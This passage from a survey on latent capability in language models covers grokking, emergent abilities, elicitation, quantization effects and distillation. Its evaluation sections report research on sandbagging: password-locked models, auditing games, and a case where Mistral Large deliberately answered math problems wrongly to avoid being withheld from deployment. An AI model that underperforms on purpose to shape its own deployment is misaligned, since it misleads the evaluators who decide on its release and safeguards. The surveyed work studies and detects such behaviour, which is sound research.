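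Contamination does not explain all of the gains. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems to compare two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B with the same number of weights. One came from the end of pretraining and the other from slightly later, after the developers had switched to data richer in math and other specific tasks. Both learned from the same stored answers and random rewards. When the answers came from the later checkpoint, that checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. Since everything else was identical, the difference must lie in the models.

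The instruction in the prompt also mattered. When Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem, one later checkpoint rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, its score never passed 23%. These are the best of 32 runs, chosen using the correct answers. Across later checkpoints, the average change from random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. Random rewards can sometimes bring out an ability, but not reliably. Gan and Isola suggest that they might work because, around some large models, most small random changes to the weights raise the score on certain tasks.

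### Do these gains follow redundancy?

Redundancy and the gains from tiny updates both tend to grow with model size, so they would probably be correlated in a survey of small and large models. Comparing models of equal size is more informative because it rules out size as the explanation. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo checkpoints of the same size that both scored 3.5% on arithmetic. After the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%.

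As training proceeds, a model may even become harder to compress while small weight changes bring out more ability. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, three-bit rounding hardly affected the 12-billion-weight Pythia model early in its training. Gröger and colleagues also tested checkpoints of Pythia-12B and found that its abilities formed in the same order as in OLMo-2, with knowledge of science arriving well after text classification. So the early checkpoints were the easiest to compress, but small weight changes could bring out the least ability from them. The two studies used different measures, and the learning rate may explain part of the rounding damage, but this pattern is the reverse of what one would expect if redundancy signaled hidden ability.

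Comparisons between model families don't support that argument either. In Gromov and colleagues' experiments, Mistral 7B tolerated the loss of more layers than an earlier generation of Qwen models did. With four or fewer TinyLoRA coefficients, Mistral barely improved, while Qwen2.5-7B improved the most among the base models of its size. Qwen's exposure to test questions may have inflated its gain.

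The way these methods work also gives little reason to expect a link between prunable weights and hidden capability, because none of them activates idle weights. TinyLoRA recombines the strongest patterns in each weight matrix, and a shift adapter relies on the frozen network to compute every answer. Deleting weights that seem unneeded on an ordinary test could therefore remove an ability that a small change would have brought out.

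Redundancy might still make an existing ability easier to reach. Gan and Isola suggest that many surplus weights help create a broad region in which random changes do little damage, so that a search can find helpful changes. Such tolerance is not enough by itself. Before pretraining, their curve-predicting network also changed little when they added noise, but there were no helpful changes to find.

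A direct test would be to prune and quantize a series of checkpoints of equal size, give each the same tiny adapter, and see whether the checkpoints that lose the least from compression also gain the most from the adapter. Mao and colleagues had suitable checkpoints and measured the gains from training, but did not measure compressibility.

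## Grokking and sudden jumps in ability

A model's ability can seem to rise suddenly during training, between a smaller model and a larger one, or in a finished model when someone finds a better way to use it. Only the last kind of jump requires latent capability, because the other two involve different weights. Surplus weights could still matter during training if they let a network switch abruptly from memorizing examples to applying a general rule. Researchers have studied this switch most closely in small networks that learn arithmetic.

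### A late jump in modular arithmetic

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in missing entries in arithmetic tables. In arithmetic modulo 97, numbers wrap around to 0 after 96, so 60 + 50 is 13. Dividing 5 by 3 gives 34, because 3 × 34 is 102, which wraps around to 5. Each number was a separate symbol without digits, so the network could learn how the numbers were related only from the equations.

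In the best-known run by Power and colleagues, the network trained on half of the 9,312 possible division equations. It answered nearly all of these correctly within 1,000 training steps. It showed little sign of learning the other half until about 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to get nearly all of them right. They called this late improvement grokking.

The network had more than enough capacity to memorize the 4,656 training answers, which contain about 31,000 bits. Even at 0.8 bits per weight, the lowest of the capacity estimates for transformers, its roughly 400,000 weights could have stored about ten times as much. But the delay also depended on the amount of data. On a task about combining permutations, when 25% to 30% of the table was used for training, removing one percentage point of the table from the training set lengthened the typical wait by 40% to 50%. With larger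 training sets, accuracy on the training and test equations rose at closer to the same time.

### Addition on a circle

Neel Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The finished network places the numbers on a circle and adds two of them by adding their angles. The angle of a number a is wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113 and k is a frequency, the number of times the sequence from 0 to 112 goes around the circle. The network represents each number by the sine and cosine of its angle, and combines two numbers using the identity

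cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. It then gives every possible answer c a score of roughly

score(c) = Σ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

where the sum runs over five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For the correct answer, every angle in the sum is a whole number of turns and every cosine is 1. The sum 60 + 70, for example, is 130, which wraps around to 17. If all five frequencies count equally, 17 scores 5 and 18 scores about −2.

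Because the researchers knew the algorithm, they could look for it earlier in training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually before a visible jump. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies remain in its output, so it falls as the circular algorithm develops. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those frequencies are removed. It rises as the network relies more on the algorithm and less on memorized answers.

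| Passes through the training data | Ordinary losses | Progress measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Training loss fell, test loss stayed high | Excluded loss fell, restricted loss stayed high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Both stayed flat | Excluded loss rose, restricted loss began to fall |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss dropped suddenly | Excluded loss leveled off, restricted loss kept falling |

Weight decay seems to drive the change. The circular algorithm can answer the training examples with smaller weights than memorization requires, so weight decay favors it and eventually removes the memorized answers. These networks never grokked without weight decay or some other pressure against overfitting. Power and colleagues' division run used no weight decay, but it trained on small random batches, and the noise from those batches may have had a similar effect.

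During the long plateau, the network had some latent capability. Its weights already contained part of a working method for addition, but the memorized answers outweighed it in the output. Training had built that method, however, and the network did not use the five frequencies in the first 1,400 passes. The researchers had to study the finished network to learn which frequencies to look for. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, researchers usually derive progress measures this way, at the end of training, and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Neel Nanda and colleagues had no general way to predict when a jump would come.

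### Are surplus weights responsible?

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, examined how many neurons a network uses before and after grokking. Each input was a list of 40 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the correct answer was the product of the numbers at the same three positions. The network had 1,000 hidden neurons and had to learn from 1,000 examples which three positions mattered. At each stage, the researchers deleted the neurons with the smallest incoming weights and found the fewest they could keep without changing any prediction.

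The number of necessary neurons fell by orders of magnitude as test accuracy jumped from chance to perfect. In five runs, only six or eight neurons remained necessary. Their weights were about as large as those of the other neurons until shortly before the jump, then grew rapidly while the rest shrank. Merrill and colleagues suggest that surplus neurons make this competition possible, since a small group can develop a general rule while a larger one still produces the memorized answers.

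The headroom argument predicts that a network will be easier to prune before its ability improves than afterward. This network was much harder to prune before its ability jumped than afterward, when more than 99% of its neurons were unnecessary even though it had nothing left to gain on the task.

Surplus weights may explain the delay better than they explain the ability. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* compared transformers of many sizes on modular division. Above a minimum size, the smaller ones learned the rule without any delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorize the training data. Consistent grokking began at roughly the size where memorizing became as fast as learning the rule. To measure the speed of memorization, the researchers used random answers and found that it took about

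12 × e^(11f)

passes through the data, where f is the share of the model's capacity that the data would fill. Data that fills half of a model's capacity therefore takes about 3,000 passes to memorize, while data that fills a tenth takes fewer than 40. Extra weights make memorization so fast that training accuracy is perfect long before the rule appears. They also reduce the number of passes needed to learn the rule, but less steeply. The predicted starting size for grokking was about 48% too high, though it ranked the ten tables tested almost perfectly.

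Other experiments also suggest that grokking does not require surplus neurons. Miller, O'Neill and Bui found grokking in linear regression, which has no hidden neurons (*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, 2023). Liu, Michaud and Tegmark produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic-like tasks (*Omnigrok*, 2022). They attribute grokking to the overall size of the weights, which can be too large for good generalization even when the training loss is low.

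### Delayed learning in language models

Language models usually see most of their training text only once, so they don't keep training on it long after memorizing it. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion weights. They grouped training texts by when the model's loss on them settled at a low value, and matched each group with similar test questions. Accuracy on the questions jumped well after the loss had settled, at different times for different groups. Meanwhile, the model began to send different texts through more similar sequences of experts.

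The jumps are weak evidence because Li and colleagues also grouped the questions by when the model began to answer them correctly for good. Accuracy in such a group has to rise around that time, even if overall accuracy improves smoothly. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) also object that the study defined grokking without a validation set, and that fine-tuning each checkpoint before testing makes it unclear whether pretraining alone produced the pattern.

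Muckatira and colleagues instead trained models with 35 to 130 million weights and tested whether they preferred grammatical sentences to slightly altered, ungrammatical ones. They split the test sentences by whether the key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text. For five of the six kinds of grammar that met their criteria, the models reached 80% accuracy on familiar phrases before unfamiliar ones. The lag was larger than random splits of the sentences would produce, but unfamiliar phrases may also contain rarer words, which would make them harder. The lag also occurred in the first 2,000 training steps, which is much less dramatic than a jump after a long plateau.

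*Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) describes a closer resemblance to grokking in models trained on repeated data. Their performance peaked, declined and then rose again, and the paper suggests grokking as a possible explanation. So far, these studies show that language models can generalize some time after they fit particular text, but not that a large model is about to improve suddenly.

### Gwern's catapulting proposal

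*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (Gwern, 2024) proposes a way to produce such a leap deliberately. Gwern argues that language models memorize so efficiently that they end up with a collection of facts and shortcuts, while human brains have far more connections, learn from far less data and generalize better. He would therefore train a network with perhaps 100 trillion weights on only about 100 million words of varied, carefully filtered text. The learning rate would repeatedly rise very high and fall again. High rates would "catapult" the network out of solutions based on memorization, and low rates would let it settle into a better one. He expects the network to perform poorly for most of its training and then improve on many tasks at once.

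Gwern rates the proposal "unlikely" and suggests testing it on small models first. In one test, researchers would train small language models on arithmetic and measure them only on the hardest 0.1% of problems. They would look for a training recipe that makes errors on those problems fall faster as models grow, even if average scores are worse at first. They could then check whether the network had learned a true arithmetic algorithm. In another test, they would train small image classifiers in the same way and see whether they resist adversarial examples, which are pictures with tiny changes designed to cause errors.

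The blogger Sean Goedecke, in *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI*, is sympathetic but undecided. As contrary evidence, he notes that BabyLM, a yearly competition to train models on very little text, has not produced a large leap in generalization in four years, and neither did an experiment that trained a 9-billion-weight model on limited data. He expects Gwern to reply that these models were too small and perhaps trained too briefly. That may be right, but almost any failure could be explained the same way, which makes Gwern's small tests more valuable. Goedecke adds that a full-scale attempt would look like a failure for weeks or months while costing billions of dollars.

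The arithmetic experiments give Gwern's proposal mixed support. Long training can replace memorization with a rule, but smaller networks learned the same rule without the long delay. His proposal requires tasks where a network can reach the better solution only if it has a very large surplus of weights, and nobody has yet demonstrated such a task. Even if he is right, the surplus would be spare capacity that a huge training run has to fill, as smaller training runs did in the experiments that retrained idle weights.

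### Jumps between model sizes

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. On a test of short addition, subtraction and multiplication problems, GPT-3 models scored near zero until they reached 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA models scored near zero until they reached 68 billion. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing at any size, but Google's PaLM succeeded with 540 billion weights.

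Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring metric creates many of these jumps. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. The score therefore stays near zero for a long time and then climbs quickly, even if the model improves steadily on individual tokens.

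Wei and colleagues had already considered this. On six tasks with apparent jumps, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose scores were still flat. But they called the metric an incomplete explanation at best, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where no answer can be partly right. Accuracy can hide progress on those tasks too, which weakens their objection. A multiple-choice question counts as wrong whether the model ranks the correct option second or last.

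Whether these sudden jumps are real is still an open question. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes abrupt and unpredictable improvements but also has a section on whether emergent abilities exist. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, warns that metrics with thresholds can create the appearance of a jump. It recommends finding a quantity that tracks an understood mechanism and testing whether its change becomes sharper under controlled conditions. Both views may be partly right, since a model's token probabilities can improve smoothly while its ability to finish a whole calculation, which is what users need, appears over a narrow range of model sizes.

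Neither side's explanation depends on idle weights. Chinchilla did much better than guessing on MMLU despite being far smaller than Gopher, so the number of weights alone does not determine when an ability appears. If progress is gradual but the metric doesn't show it, a smaller model may have a weak form of the ability, which repeated attempts could sometimes reveal. For example, a model that gets each token of a ten-token answer right with probability 0.5 has about a 62% chance of producing the full answer at least once in 1,000 attempts.

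### Chain-of-thought prompting

A model's ability can also jump without any change to its weights. Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its final answer, usually by showing it a few worked examples. In Wei and colleagues' LaMDA results, it beat ordinary prompting on math word problems only in models with around 100 billion weights. GPT-3 had passed that size in 2020, but the technique became widely known only in 2022. So for about two years, people probably had models with an ability that few were using.

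This is better evidence of latent capability than a rise in scores during training. It is also better in one respect than the gains from tiny weight updates, because prompting changes no weights. The worked examples supply some information, but they are too short to teach arithmetic from scratch. Wei and colleagues also list a version without examples that worked in GPT-3 with 175 billion weights.

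The improvement requires extra computation. A transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many sequential steps it can carry out before it produces a token. When it writes down an intermediate result, it can read that result on the next pass and continue from there. The ability therefore depends on both the existing weights and the additional passes through them. More writing does not always help, and in Gromov and colleagues' experiment it lowered the MMLU score of the unpruned Llama-2-70B.

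Chain-of-thought prompting runs the same network more times, and nothing about it suggests that it activates weights that pruning would have identified as spare. A long solution also gives a network damaged by pruning more chances to make a mistake. An engineer who pruned a model based on short answers, before anyone knew about chain-of-thought prompting, could have deleted weights that the method needed.

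## Capability evaluations and the abilities they miss

Companies and governments test AI models to decide whether to release them and with what safeguards. They may want to know whether a model could do a programmer's job or help someone build a weapon. Before chain-of-thought prompting was widely known, testing a model only on short answers would have underestimated what it could do. An evaluation therefore has to estimate what a model could do for someone who knows how to get the most out of it, as well as what it does when simply asked.

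*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of tasks. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt, one that doesn't supply the capability itself, would make it do so. Asking a model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. This definition makes it hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because a better prompt might exist.

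*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities describes only one test configuration if it omits the elicitation method. The paper cites results from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, showing that changing the elicitation method made much more difference than changing the model version on some tasks where the model acts as an agent.

### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

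Researchers can't easily check an elicitation method on ordinary models, because nobody knows the models' full abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore made models with a known hidden ability. They fine-tuned models with about 7 billion weights to perform at full ability when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They used each "password-locked" model's score with the password as the measure of its ability, and tested how much of that ability they could recover without the password.

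Fine-tuning on a single good worked example often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving math problems. MMLU needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because its multiple-choice answers are single letters, which carry little information and are easy to memorize. Examples from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others.

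The method did worse when the examples were poor. Training on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, often left performance far below the hidden level. When the task was to explain what was wrong with a piece of code, even good examples did not recover all of the hidden ability. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to check answers, recovered most of the coding ability. It worked poorly on math when the locked model was imitating a 1-billion-weight model that almost never solved a problem, because there were too few successes to reinforce. These failures would matter most when a model is better at a task than its testers, because they could not write good examples for it.

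Hofstätter and colleagues made a second kind of locked model for *The Elicitation Game*, using a technique called circuit breaking to make the ability harder to recover. Prompting recovered multiple-choice performance from both kinds, but on a coding task only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) later tried several methods on four of these models, all built from Mistral models. The table gives accuracy after each method.

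| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning the model's answer for it | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

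An evaluator who relied on one method could have missed much of what a model could do. On the locked base model, examples in the prompt worked about twice as well as fine-tuning all the weights, and on the circuit-broken base model the reverse was true. Fine-tuning may have done poorly on the locked models because it had too few examples. Niyigaba and colleagues used four examples in their main experiments, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions.

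Abilities that researchers have deliberately hidden may also be easier to recover than those that simply go unnoticed. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their models had been trained specifically on the hidden skill, which probably kept it easy to recover. In a test on small transformers, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterward.

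### Gains in models with nothing hidden

A large gain from one example doesn't prove that a model was hiding something. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues, most of them at Britain's AI Security Institute, describe a contest to detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other team had to identify which models were sandbagging.

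Training on a single correct demonstration of a task restored the full performance of both underperforming models on that task. It also raised some ordinary models' scores. One gained 10 percentage points on the GPQA science questions, and Llama-3.1-8B gained 10 on a set of reasoning problems. One of the underperforming models gained about 35 points on a set of hacking challenges, compared with only 13 from the password.

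Some of these gains probably came from new learning. On tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100% after training because their opponent always played the same way, so they could win by copying the demonstrated moves. The testers also kept the training checkpoint that scored highest on the evaluation itself, which favors lucky results.

The demonstration also had to come from the task being tested. The model that underperformed only on the hacking challenges did not improve on them after training on other tasks. Taylor and colleagues conclude that restoring performance may be more practical than finding out why it was low. An evaluator who only needs to know what a model can do doesn't have to determine whether a low score came from sandbagging or a bad prompt.

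### Would a measure of redundancy have flagged these models?

None of these studies measured how many weights could be pruned from the password-locked models without hurting performance, but there is little reason to expect that figure to help detect hidden capability. Without the password, a locked model behaves like a much weaker one, so it might look just as prunable as a large model that really is bad at the task.

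One model in the auditing contest had redundant layers but no hidden ability. It was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B padded with extra layers that passed their input through unchanged, so removing them would not have affected its answers. The testers expected a model of its apparent size to outperform the original Llama, and when it didn't, they wrongly judged it to be sandbagging. They had inferred unseen ability from surplus weights, much as in the headroom argument.

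Deleting the right parts of a network can reveal a hidden ability, as Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They trained a small transformer to count letters in a string, mostly the letter *a*, and then fine-tuned it to count the letter *b* on data where *b* always appeared once more than *a*. The network seems to have kept counting *a* and learned to add one. After gentle fine-tuning, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count *a* and made it worse at counting *b*.

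Niyigaba and colleagues found something similar in larger models. They told Mistral-24B to answer questions wrongly, then switched off a small share of its attention heads, the components that let each token use information from earlier ones. This raised accuracy on 13,228 MMLU questions by 12 to 18 points, depending on how they chose the heads. Switching off random heads from the same layers lowered accuracy by 0.8 points.

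In both experiments, the researchers needed information about the hidden ability before they could choose what to delete. Jain and colleagues looked for the neurons whose removal most improved performance on the old task. Niyigaba and colleagues compared the heads' activity when the model answered honestly and when it did not. The share of a network that engineers can prune does not provide that information.

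### Random noise as a detector

Adding random noise to the weights seems to avoid this problem, since the tester doesn't have to know where the ability is. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, reasoned that noise would sometimes disrupt a model's underperformance before it destroyed the underlying ability. They tested each model at about 100 strengths of noise, repeated this with five sets of random numbers, and calculated

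improvement ratio = best score with noise / score without noise

The ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for models trying to do well, and between 1.18 and 10.3 for sandbagging models. Two password-locked models had ratios of 5.0 and 3.1 without their passwords, and about 1.0 with them.

In the most realistic test, the researchers told Mistral Large to do its best but let it find a note warning that it would not be deployed if it did too well at math. The original model solved 66.6% of 30 GSM8K problems, and two noisy copies solved all of them. The original's written reasoning described answering wrongly to avoid that outcome, while the noisy copies' reasoning did not mention the note.

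The ratio can exaggerate a recovery when the starting score is very low. Suppose a model picks wrong answers on purpose and scores 5% on questions with four options. If noise only makes it guess at random, its score rises to 25%, a ratio of 5, even though it has recovered no knowledge. Random guessing can't explain the GSM8K results, because it rarely solves a math problem.

Tice and colleagues assumed that adding noise to a model's weights would almost never substantially improve a model that was already performing as well as it could. Gan and Isola later found random weight changes that improved ordinary pretrained models, more often in larger ones. So when noise raises a model's score, it may show only that the original prompt or answer format was poor.

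Later tests of noise on locked models were discouraging. Taylor and colleagues found an average ratio of 1.094 on tasks where their models underperformed and 1.038 where they did not, and the two sets of ratios overlapped considerably. On the four locked models that Niyigaba and colleagues tested, noise left accuracy at 16% or lower, though other methods recovered much more. Noise worked better on models that had only been told to underperform, but not reliably. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on MMLU rose from 16.5% to an average of 40.7%, with large differences between runs, while GPT-OSS-20B did not improve.

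If adding noise to a model's weights raises its score, an evaluator therefore has a reason to investigate further, but a flat score doesn't rule out hidden ability. This differs from a redundancy test, which checks whether the score holds steady when the weights are disturbed.

### How evaluators allow for missed ability

Evaluators usually try many elicitation methods and then leave a margin for abilities those methods miss. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists better prompts, tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several answers, and software that guides a model through repeated attempts. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

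Under the protocol, researchers should set a proper baseline, run a pilot study, keep test questions out of the material used for elicitation, and report failures as well as successes. The protocol also accounts for differences among malicious users in skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. A method that requires a large computing cluster provides little evidence of what an amateur could do, but it may be a fair test of what a government could do.

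Similar requirements appear in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and match the abilities of likely misusers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The code's examples of elicitation include fine-tuning, tools and more computation per question. The institute's comparison of eight developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, mentions cybersecurity tests with flexible token limits and weapons-related tests that report whether any of five attempts succeeded.

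When a model is fine-tuned before a test, the test result depends on the quality of the training examples. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had evaluated Claude 3 for some dangerous capabilities after fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier Claude model. Their results with Llama 7B suggest that fine-tuning on a weaker model's answers can leave part of the stronger model's ability hidden.

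Safety margins are meant to cover abilities that elicitation misses and those that later improvements add. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's plan for "early warning evaluations", which measure how close a model is to a dangerous level of capability. The company says it may test more often, or change the score that triggers an alert, if progress is too fast for its safety buffer. Suppose a score of 60% would be dangerous and better elicitation has added up to 15 points on similar tests. The alert should then be set no higher than 45%, and lower still to allow for progress before the next test.

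It is hard to know how large the margin should be. The same assessment gave the company 50% for showing that its elicitation matched what potential attackers could do. It acknowledged the company's commitment to intensive elicitation but found no justification that the evaluations were comprehensive enough. A developer could provide such evidence by making its own locked model, hiding a known ability in a copy of its model and reporting how much of that ability the evaluation team recovers.

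### Testing the compressed copy

An evaluation of the full model may not describe the version people use, since many run pruned or quantized copies. Modest pruning can cut a reasoning model's score on hard problems by almost half. Quantization usually preserves the average score much better, but it can still change many individual answers.

In *The Vulnerability Window* (2026), a four-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B judged which of two answers was better. It disagreed with the full model in 6.37% of cases, but its accuracy was only 0.07 percentage points higher because 96 decisions went from wrong to right and 94 went from right to wrong. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) also reports roughly equal numbers of changes in each direction for Llama-2-70B and other models. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) describes further studies in which models' behavior diverged at moderate levels of quantization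 although their accuracy seemed intact.

These changes mostly affect close decisions. *The Vulnerability Window* treats rounding as random noise added to the margin m, the gap between the model's scores for its two options. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the chance that the decision flips is

P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A decision with a margin equal to σ flips 16% of the time. At twice that margin the chance is 2.3%, and at three times it is 0.1%. The formula overestimated the number of flips in the specialized judging models on which the paper tested it, but over 95% of flips in one set of tests did have margins below 2σ.

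*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) found a similar concentration in a model called Clef-flash. The full model gave its preferred answer a probability below 70% on only 16% of the questions, but those questions accounted for 86% and 90% of the changed answers in two four-bit copies and nearly all of them in two eight-bit copies. One four-bit copy also changed a few confident answers, 11 of the 18,125 to which the full model gave a probability of at least 90%. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) also found that uncertain answers were the most likely to change, so a full model's fairness results may not hold for its compressed copy either.

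Close decisions matter more in long tasks. If a compressed model chose differently from the full model at 6.37% of steps, independently each time, it would do so at least once in 73% of 20-step tasks. Not every difference would cause a failure, but a test of single answers could not show how many did.

The full model's score is still a useful indication of what its compressed copies may be able to do, especially after light quantization. But a compressed copy can exceed that score, because compression can restore knowledge that developers meant to remove. Evaluators should therefore repeat the most important tests, including the elicitation, on each version that people will use. They also shouldn't conclude that the full model lacks an ability after testing only a compressed copy.

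### What to measure instead of the prunable share

An evaluator can directly measure how much a model's ability could rise by recording its score on unseen problems after one worked example, then ten, then a hundred. The evaluator can do the same with more attempts per problem and more fine-tuning. The tests should continue up to the budget of the people who might use or misuse the model. They could show a large difference between two models with the same initial score if one improves sharply after a single example and the other needs thousands.

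A control model helps to distinguish recovered ability from new learning. Jain and colleagues trained small language models to write stories, some with plot twists, and then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. With one fine-tuning method, only 12% of the stories still had a twist, the same share as in a control model that had never seen twists in pretraining. The researchers then trained both models to write twists:

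| Training steps | Twists after pretraining with them | Twists in the control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The models started with identical scores, and the control had caught up by the end, so only the speed of improvement showed which model had kept something from its earlier training. Counting the bits each model has to learn, as in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, could make such comparisons more exact.

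For a large language model, a control that never saw the relevant material may be too expensive to train, but an evaluator can still report the score reached at each level of effort. These scores are more useful for a release decision than the number of weights an engineer could remove, and using them doesn't require settling whether the last few points were recovered or newly learned.

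## Distillation and the overhang argument

If distillation produces a small student that does a job nearly as well as its large teacher, the chips that ran one teacher can run many students. One version of the headroom argument therefore doesn't need hidden ability, because a developer could get more from the abilities a model already shows by running more copies. Forecasters discuss this possibility as a form of overhang, which means unused resources, such as hardware, methods or latent capability, that could let AI ability or its use rise quickly. How much compression adds to the overhang depends on what abilities students keep and on what many copies of a model can do that one copy cannot.

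### Learning from a teacher's wrong answers

A classifier gives each possible answer i a score zᵢ, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T)

T, the temperature, is normally 1. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, raised it so that the student could learn from the teacher's small probabilities as well as its top answer. Suppose a teacher sees a photo of a BMW and gives "BMW" a score of 10, "garbage truck" 5 and "carrot" 0:

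| Temperature | BMW | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.3% | 0.67% | 0.0045% |
| 5 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |

An ordinary label contains only the right answer. The softened probabilities also reflect that a BMW looks more like a garbage truck than a carrot, and their values are large enough to affect training. The student learns to match these probabilities at the same high temperature, then runs at a temperature of 1.

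Hinton and colleagues trained a network with two layers of 1,200 neurons to read handwritten digits, and it made 67 errors on the test. A network with two layers of 800 neurons made 146 errors when it learned from labels alone and 74 when it also learned from the larger network's softened outputs. The smaller network therefore had capacity that its ordinary training had left unused. Some of the gain might have been possible without the larger network's outputs, since the larger network had trained with shifted images and protection against overfitting and the smaller one had neither.

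In another test, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognized 877 of the 1,010 3s in the test set. Raising its bias for the answer "3" increased that to 996. The researchers used the test digits to choose the new bias, but a single number could hardly encode what a 3 looks like. This is a small, clear case of latent capability, and the capability came from the teacher's outputs for other digits, not from idle weights.

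Distillation can also replace several networks with one. Ten speech recognition networks combined classified 61.1% of short sound segments correctly, compared with 58.9% for a single network. A student network the size of one of them reached 60.8%, keeping most of the gain with about a tenth of the computation.

Language models can learn from a teacher model's next-token probabilities or from text the teacher generates. DeepSeek-AI used the second method in 2025 to fine-tune smaller Qwen and Llama models on solutions from its reasoning model R1. Those smaller models were already pretrained, so only part of their skill came from R1.

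### When a teacher saves computation

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights to find out when distillation is worthwhile. They predicted a student's next-token loss with a formula of this form:

L_student = L_teacher + g × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

N is the student's number of weights, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and the other constants come from the data. The factor g grows as the teacher's loss falls. A better teacher therefore provides better outputs to learn from, but they are harder to imitate, and beyond some point a better teacher produces a worse student, an effect researchers call the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher's size matters only through its loss, and that the gap reflects how well each network can learn, not just its size.

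To get around the gap, *BRIDGE* (2025) puts a mid-sized model between teacher and student. Its largest student, a Llama model with 1 billion weights, still improved more than the three smaller students.

Distillation requires computation to run the teacher as well as to train the student. Running a network takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and training it takes about six. If the teacher is ten times the student's size, running it over the student's training text takes more than three times as much computation as training the student. A developer can reduce the computation per student by storing the teacher's outputs and reusing them for several students.

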